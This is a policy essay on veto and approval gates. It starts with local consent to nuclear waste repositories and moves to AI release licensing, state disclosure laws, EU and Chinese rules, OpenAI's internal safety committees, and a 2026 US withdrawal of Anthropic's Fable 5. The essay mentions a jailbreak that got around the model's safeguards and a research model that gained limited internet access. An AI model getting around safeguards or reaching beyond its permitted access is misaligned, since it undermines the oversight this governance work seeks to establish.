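| Storuman, 1995 | Municipality | None | No, 71% in a referendum |
| Malå, 1997 | Municipality | None | No, 54% in a referendum |
| Eurajoki, 2000 | Municipality, with no override | Olkiluoto reactors | Yes, 20 to 7 |
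| Nidwalden, 1995 and 2002 | Canton, with no override | None | No, 52% and 58% in referendums |
| Cumbria, 2013 | County, under a government promise | Sellafield | No, 7 to 3 in the cabinet |
| Östhammar, 2020 | Municipality, with a limited override | Forsmark reactors | Yes, 38 to 7 |

Every host in the table had some power to refuse, so that power alone cannot explain why some agreed and others did not. The strength of the veto does not explain it either, since Nidwalden had a final veto and refused, while Östhammar agreed under a veto that the government could in theory set aside.

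An existing nuclear industry is a better predictor of local consent. Both places that agreed had reactors, and most of the places that refused had no nuclear site. In Finland, surveys in the late 1990s showed clear majorities for a repository in Eurajoki and Loviisa, the two candidates with reactors, and only minorities in the two without. People in a reactor town often work at the plant or know someone who does. They also already live beside the spent fuel, so burying it may reduce their risk. But Varberg, which had reactors, would not allow a study, and Cumbria refused despite having the Sellafield nuclear site.

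The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg surveyed residents of four municipalities that were considering the repository. In *Local Acceptance of a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository* (2004), he found that their views depended on their attitude to nuclear power, how they saw the risk, and trust. Attitudes to nuclear power depend largely on where the industry already is. Trust is harder to separate from the veto, because the right to refuse may be one reason people trust a developer. Swedish municipalities also received money from the national nuclear waste fund to hire their own experts, which may have mattered as much as the veto.

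The evidence on payments is mixed. Money probably helped in Eurajoki, where Posiva agreed to lease an old manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for the elderly, and the town could expect more property tax. But in the spring of 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village in Nidwalden next to Wellenberg, and found that offering money could reduce support. When first asked, 50.8 percent said they would accept the repository. When the question was repeated with an offer of 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year for each resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The economists then raised the offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

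Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty. Some people may also have taken a large offer as a sign of a large danger, although the interviews gave little support for this. These were survey answers, however, and when Wolfenschiessen voted on the project in 1994, about three-fifths of voters backed it, with compensation on offer to the community. People may find it more acceptable to pay for a village's school and roads than to pay each resident, and they may also answer more proudly when their answer decides nothing.

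Local vetoes were easier to work around in Finland and Sweden because old, hard bedrock lies under most of both countries. A company refused by several municipalities could still find adequate rock in a willing one. Posiva considered all four of its final candidates suitable. Switzerland had fewer alternatives, and some geologists thought Cumbria's rock was too complicated even if residents agreed. A developer with only one usable site has to negotiate with a single community, which puts it in a much weaker position.

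Broader comparisons also fail to isolate the effect of a veto. Howard Kunreuther, Kevin Fitzgerald and Thomas Aarts (1993) sent questionnaires to people involved in 29 successful and unsuccessful attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. Trust between the developer and the community was an important factor in success, as was a belief that the facility met local needs. But the outcome of a siting dispute may have affected how people remembered the level of trust. A proper test would compare similar communities with and without a veto, which is difficult because developers avoid places that seem hostile and stay where they feel welcome.

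A more modest version of the claim has decent support. Sweden's veto became useful once SKB began to treat a refusal as final and look elsewhere. Östhammar could then allow drilling in the early 2000s without agreeing to a repository, and spend almost twenty years learning about the design before it had to decide. The veto made the early steps less risky for the council, though it didn't necessarily make anyone like the project more. It also saved SKB from spending more years on places such as Storuman. Nevada never had that kind of choice over Yucca Mountain, because Congress had ruled out every other site before the state could object.

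### Which community holds the veto

In Britain and Switzerland, the people closest to the proposed site were more willing to accept it than the wider area was. Copeland wanted to continue when Cumbria did not, and Wolfenschiessen voted for the repository in 1994, a year before its canton rejected it. This makes sense if the nearest community gets most of the jobs and money, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if opposition depended mainly on distance from the danger.

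The result can therefore depend on who counts as the host. In Finland and Sweden the veto belonged to the municipality, the smallest unit of government, and neighbouring municipalities had none. If the surrounding regions had also needed to agree, Eurajoki and Östhammar might have been overruled, as Copeland was. A narrow definition makes agreement easier to reach, partly by excluding neighbours who would share some of the risk and traffic but receive little of the tax revenue.

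## Early proposals and first laws for gating AI releases, 2023 to 2025

A powerful AI model has no host community, because the people it might harm could live anywhere. The first proposals for AI gates therefore gave a national regulator the power to refuse a release, and most called for an approval licence like the one for new drugs. No American legislature passed such a licensing requirement from 2023 to 2025, but California and New York passed laws that require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

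### The first licensing proposals

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, had made a similar suggestion to senators in April.

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described how a licence might work. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A developer would need a licence before widely deploying a frontier model, and would keep it only while meeting safety standards. The developer would have to assess the model's risks, let outside experts examine it, choose safeguards based on the results and keep watching for new dangers after release.

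They thought a second licence, for development, might also be needed to guard against theft before release and to cover internal use.

The paper recommended licences only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and it warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too vague for a law, and that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Licensing might also protect big companies from smaller rivals that couldn't afford to comply.

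Two months later Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework for a law. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

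The framework set no deadline for the oversight body and did not specify whether licences would cover companies or individual models. A licensed company could release new models without further permission as long as its testing programme was in place, but if each model needed a licence, the company could not release one until the body approved it. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

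Four other senators published a framework in April 2024 that dealt only with extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks (Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). It suggested tiered licences, under which a low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. This was a useful refinement because it gave the regulator an option between approving and refusing a release.

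### A licence modelled on aircraft certification

The most detailed plan of the period, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), borrowed from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. It would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any existing model had used.

Because of the same risk of theft, the regulator's control would begin before training. To get permission to train, the developer would describe the model and its security, and predict the model's performance at set points during training. If the model performed much better than predicted, the regulator could pause the run. The developer would therefore risk a delay if it guessed too low, and have to pay for security it didn't need if it guessed too high.

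During training, the regulator would write a list of safety requirements for that model, and the developer would plan a test for each. After training, the developer would run the tests. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without revealing which ones. If the model passed, a certificate would specify where and how the developer could deploy it. The regulator could later suspend or revoke the certificate. No step would go ahead just because the regulator missed a deadline.

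*Certified Safe* supports the comparison by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths since 2010. But that count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the plane and left much of the assessment to Boeing employees. A new AI agency would have far less experience than the FAA and might depend even more on the applicant.

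The plan also assumed that each developer would release a new generation of models every year or two. In 2025 alone, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A regulator could treat some of these as minor updates, but it would need to examine them to know which.

Other proposals focused on getting companies to comply with a gate. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed that regulators eventually authorise each risky release, and that governments stop companies that refuse oversight from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argued that the FDA's control over market entry gives drug companies a strong reason to comply, whereas rich technology companies can budget for fines.

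### Doubts about the drug model

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, was less sure that drug approval would work as a model for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell identified four ways in which the model fits AI poorly.

Approving an AI model differs from approving a drug in four ways. First, a drug is a fixed substance at a fixed dose, but a developer can retrain a model after approval, and customers can connect it to new tools. Second, drug reviewers know roughly which harms to look for, while nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, let alone estimate how likely each outcome is. Third, a drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, but an AI model can harm people who never use it. Fourth, responsibility for an AI product may be spread among the developer, companies that adapt the model and businesses that build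 services on it.

Carpenter and Ezell left approval open as an option but recommended first learning from lighter forms of regulation and improving the tests. Their point about the product is probably the most awkward for anyone designing a gate, because the law has to specify which changes send a model back for review. Their point about harm to others partly supports a gate. If harm spreads beyond the customers, warning them is not enough, and stopping a bad model early is more valuable.

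Better tests have been slow to develop. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and noted that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher supported approval in principle but thought ordinary agency procedure might be too slow for AI. They also examined whether a licence could survive a free-speech challenge.

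### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill was stricter than the state laws that followed, but it did not require developers to get a licence. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

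The developer would have judged that risk itself. No official had to approve the release, so it would have gone ahead unless the state intervened. An early plan for a state division to oversee frontier models was no longer in the bill by August. The state attorney general could have sued, and a developer that judged badly might have faced a penalty or a court order.

The shutdown requirement was among the bill's most controversial parts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, and legislators limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. The bill also placed duties on operators of large computing centres and on auditors. European negotiators had never seriously considered a mandatory shutdown power, despite the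 EU's reputation for heavy regulation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but did not. It has not overridden a governor since about 1980.

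A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers few companies. It uses the same computing threshold and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This suggests that narrow coverage was not his main objection to SB 1047. He could probably accept SB 53 because it requires much less of the companies it covers.

### New York gives up its bar on unsafe releases

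New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to remove the bar on unsafe releases and other provisions. Earlier changes had removed its requirement for outside audits and its protection for whistleblowers.

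The amended Act closely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents to the state.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the developer releases it anyway. The June text could have made the release itself illegal. Under the final text, the state would need to show that the developer broke its published framework, misled the public or failed to report something. If the framework allows the release, the developer probably complies with this law.

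These disclosure laws can still make a company's own gate partly binding. If a developer promises not to release models above a certain level of danger, California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that promise. But the developer chooses the level, and it can change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. A careful company therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

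### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme, including classified tests, within 90 days (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

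Readers disagreed about how strong the bill was. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that no model could go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the bill would give the department no real oversight power, but that its penalties would create a regulatory scheme in practice.

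The second reading is closer to the text. The bill bars developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the programme, but it does not require the model to pass the tests. A company could apparently cooperate fully, get terrible results and release the model the next day. It could probably also release a model that the department never tested. The bill would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, so a real licence might have come later.

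The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and has not become law. A much larger draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn includes a similar programme with mandatory participation.

The proposals and laws compare as follows:

| Proposal or law | What the developer would need before release | If the authority does nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | A licence | No release | Proposal only |
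| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | A licence, for the company or for each model | Unclear | Never enacted |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Approval at several stages, starting before training | No training or release | Proposal only |
| SB 1047, 2024 | A safety protocol, a means of shutdown and its own judgment that the risk was reasonable | Release allowed | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | A safety protocol and its own judgment that the risk was reasonable | Release allowed | Amended |
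| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | A published framework and information about the model | Release allowed | Enacted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Participation in federal testing | Release probably allowed | In committee |

### Why disclosure won

Disclosure requirements covered things that many companies already did. Leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic proposed a disclosure law in 2025. CSIS found that the modest bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones failed. The same few companies also gave their views to legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, so they could soon reuse an objection that had worked elsewhere.

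States also faced federal pressure. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws before dropping it, and that December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court. A governor who wanted a law to survive had good reason to choose one that the industry would accept.

A disclosure law is also much easier to run than a licensing law, which requires a state to hire people who can judge models and to take the blame for delays and mistakes. A state can start collecting documents with a small office. Given how poor the tests were, disclosure was a defensible first step, and Anderljung and colleagues had wanted regulators to see more of what developers were doing. But a regulator that learns of a danger from a published report still needs the power to act on it, and the disclosure laws mostly do not grant that power. Illinois went somewhat further in 2026 by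 requiring outside audits, though its auditors cannot block a release.

The choice of which models to cover remains a weakness in all these laws. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ training operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Developers often keep their figures secret, so the true number may have been higher. Still, a gate based on training size can miss a smaller model that is more capable.

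### The European and Chinese gates

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without permission. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of it becoming clear that it will. Developers of these models have extra duties, including risk assessment, and the Commission can extend those duties to smaller models by designating them.

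Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model and then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and accept binding promises in place of an order. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU courts, but member governments have no special procedure for overruling it. These powers are only four months old, so there is little practice to judge them by.

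China's system is much closer to an approval licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and a filing. The company applies to the provincial internet regulator, which checks the application and passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials test the service before accepting the filing, and if they do not act, the company has to wait. By the end of March 2025, the national regulator had accepted 346 services.

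The technical standard for these assessments sets unusually concrete thresholds. Companies must test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The 5 percent limit is sensible because without it a company could pass with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

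But the standard mainly tests what a chatbot will say, with political content high on its list of risks. It is a weaker check on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that does not reach the Chinese public, so they do not cover some of the stages that worried Anderljung and colleagues. A company that fails can seek a remedy under China's general administrative law, but changing the model and applying again is presumably easier than challenging the regulator.

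In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get government approval before offering untested AI models to the public, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

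### Vetoes inside OpenAI

With few outside bodies able to stop a release, much depends on the companies' own committees. OpenAI has had at least three internal gates.

OpenAI's oldest release gate is the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. Both companies were supposed to clear the most capable models with the board before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. When a former OpenAI researcher described this to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed it.

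The journalist Keach Hagey describes two more problems in her book *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. He later told a senior colleague that the company's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo could skip the board, but the top lawyer denied saying so. The companies have published little about how the board votes or who can overrule it. On this record, people could avoid a veto by not asking the board for a decision.

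The second gate is the Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent committee of OpenAI's board in September 2024. The committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware placed the committee under the nonprofit that controls the company. The agreements also confirmed that the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

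OpenAI's executives have no formal power to overrule the committee. The nonprofit's board could presumably do so by replacing the committee's members, though the attorneys general would scrutinize the move. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI respects the committee's objections or the committee never objects.

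Formal authority may not be enough to make a veto hold. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power by dismissing the CEO, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A committee that blocked a valuable model would face similar pressure from people with shares in the company, even if they had no formal power to overturn its decision.

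OpenAI described the newest gate in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review covers internal use, which most of the bills had left to the developer. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, written arguments, based on evidence, that a model is safe enough. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

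The reviewers still work for a company that earns money by releasing models, and its managers can rewrite an internal rule. If the rule is part of the framework that California requires OpenAI to publish, the company would at least have to announce and explain any material change.

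## The United States in 2026: voluntary review and an order to withdraw two models

In June 2026 the US government made one company withdraw two frontier models and persuaded another to delay the public launch of a third. Congress had passed no law creating a gate for AI models, and President Trump had just signed an order stating that it did not authorise licensing. Officials relied instead on export controls and informal requests.

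### From a 90-day review to a voluntary 30 days

In April Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave access to selected companies and agencies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. The White House then considered an executive order on vetting such models (Fortune, 2026).

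The draft that companies saw on 19 May asked developers to submit certain frontier models at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump was due to sign it two days later in front of the heads of five AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March, had phoned him that day to object, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models officials were most likely to review, supported it.

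The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. Sacks got the review cut to 30 days and kept it voluntary, although others pushed to make it compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

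In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so there is no separate waiting period before the public launch. Many summaries, including Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), instead place the 30 days before general release.

One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it applies only to that section. Another clause, standard in executive orders, preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports. A third clause prevents anyone from using the order as grounds for suing the government.

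The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

### How Fable 5 came off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and before the framework existed. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

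On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the company, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

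Lutnick's letter did not order a shutdown. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The category takes in nearly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the requirement applied immediately, so the company cut off everyone. A rule about foreigners therefore worked as a withdrawal order for Americans as well. (It could work only because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled.)

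Allied governments lost access too. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and had to withdraw it days later. On 5 June, Trump had told national security agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observed that the government had now made a supplier do this to America's allies.

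### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering products that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

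The regulation is a poor match for the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

It is harder to say whether someone abroad who sends a request to a model on an American server has received an export. The model's weights never leave the server, and the user sees only an answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

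The government has two possible replies. One is that giving someone access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can copy much of the model's ability through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* counters that export rules don't stop a company from giving a foreigner in the United States a finished piece of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously work out its source code.

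The other reply, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein discussed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. This argument is more promising, but by itself it justifies blocking only those answers. It supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, so the legal case depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

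An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the courts little time to review them. Export law also gives challengers fewer grounds for a lawsuit, because it exempts most of the department's decisions from the general statute on judicial review.

### How the ban ended

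On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off the market. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extremely strong.

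Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. DW reported that Lutnick, in his letter, linked the lifting of the controls to commitments by the company, including one to detect and deal with security risks. The executive order had let each developer decide whether to offer early access. But Anthropic made its offer while two of its main products were off the market, so it is hard to call the offer entirely voluntary.

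The jailbreak now looks minor. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to be lifted, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

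Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and its first account was less complete than its later one. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the ban, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. Still, if attackers could get the same help from models that remained on sale, taking Fable 5 away from everyone achieved very little.

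Officials could not be sure of that on 12 June, which is the better defence of what they did. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* noted that Anthropic itself had judged the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get round Fable 5's safeguards, they might in effect have that version. Sacks went further, describing the danger as access to a working "cyber weapon", and blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the problem or pause.

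This argument supports a short suspension while someone checks the report. Anthropic pointed out on the first night that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and testing that claim should have taken days at most. The full ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Part of that time went on building and testing the classifier, which made the model somewhat safer and somewhat more annoying to use. But by then officials were asking for better safeguards rather than dealing with an emergency.

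### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while the ban was in force. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Because Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, he also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

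OpenAI had planned an open launch but agreed to stagger the rollout. On 26 June it opened a limited preview that customers needed government clearance to join, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

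CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI announced that night that GPT-5.6 would be generally available on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

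This was legally correct, but OpenAI itself had said that it received a green light, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (2026). Lutnick had used similar language about the other case, writing on X that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the company blog Paubox. Officials had in effect vetoed a wide launch and then lifted the veto, without issuing an order that OpenAI could contest.

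The Fable 5 ban probably made the request more persuasive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). But OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the ban, and might have accepted some delay anyway.

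Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 13 days of restricted access made GPT-5.6 safer. He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not publish it. The order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that documents being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that officials went through the framework the next day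 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, it covers only closed models (those whose weights are not public) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk. It apparently defines neither the capabilities nor the risk. Various officials run the review, which lasts up to 30 days, and no single agency is in charge.

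During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan took this limit to include the developer's own staff, in which case the framework partly covers internal use. But officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and staff may have been using them for months by then.

Smaller developers complained that only a handful of companies had been involved. Some makers of open-weight models worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval, although being left out also spares them the review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that the public could not rely on a rulebook that only technology companies had seen.

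It is reasonable to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. The government seems to have much less reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take or what a company can do if it disagrees. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026).

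### The charge of favouritism

Conner also argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the export controls, the GPT-5.6 preview and the secret framework together amounted to licensing without a statute. By his account, the president could decide which standards a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could have it. The centre is a liberal think tank, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

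Conner worried most about political abuse. Before an election, the administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics. He had no evidence that any of these things had happened, but under an unpublished framework, outsiders would struggle to find out if one did.

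Anthropic's history with the administration made the suspicion more plausible. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had made Anthropic the first American company it had ever labelled a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court. When the government imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, although one official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

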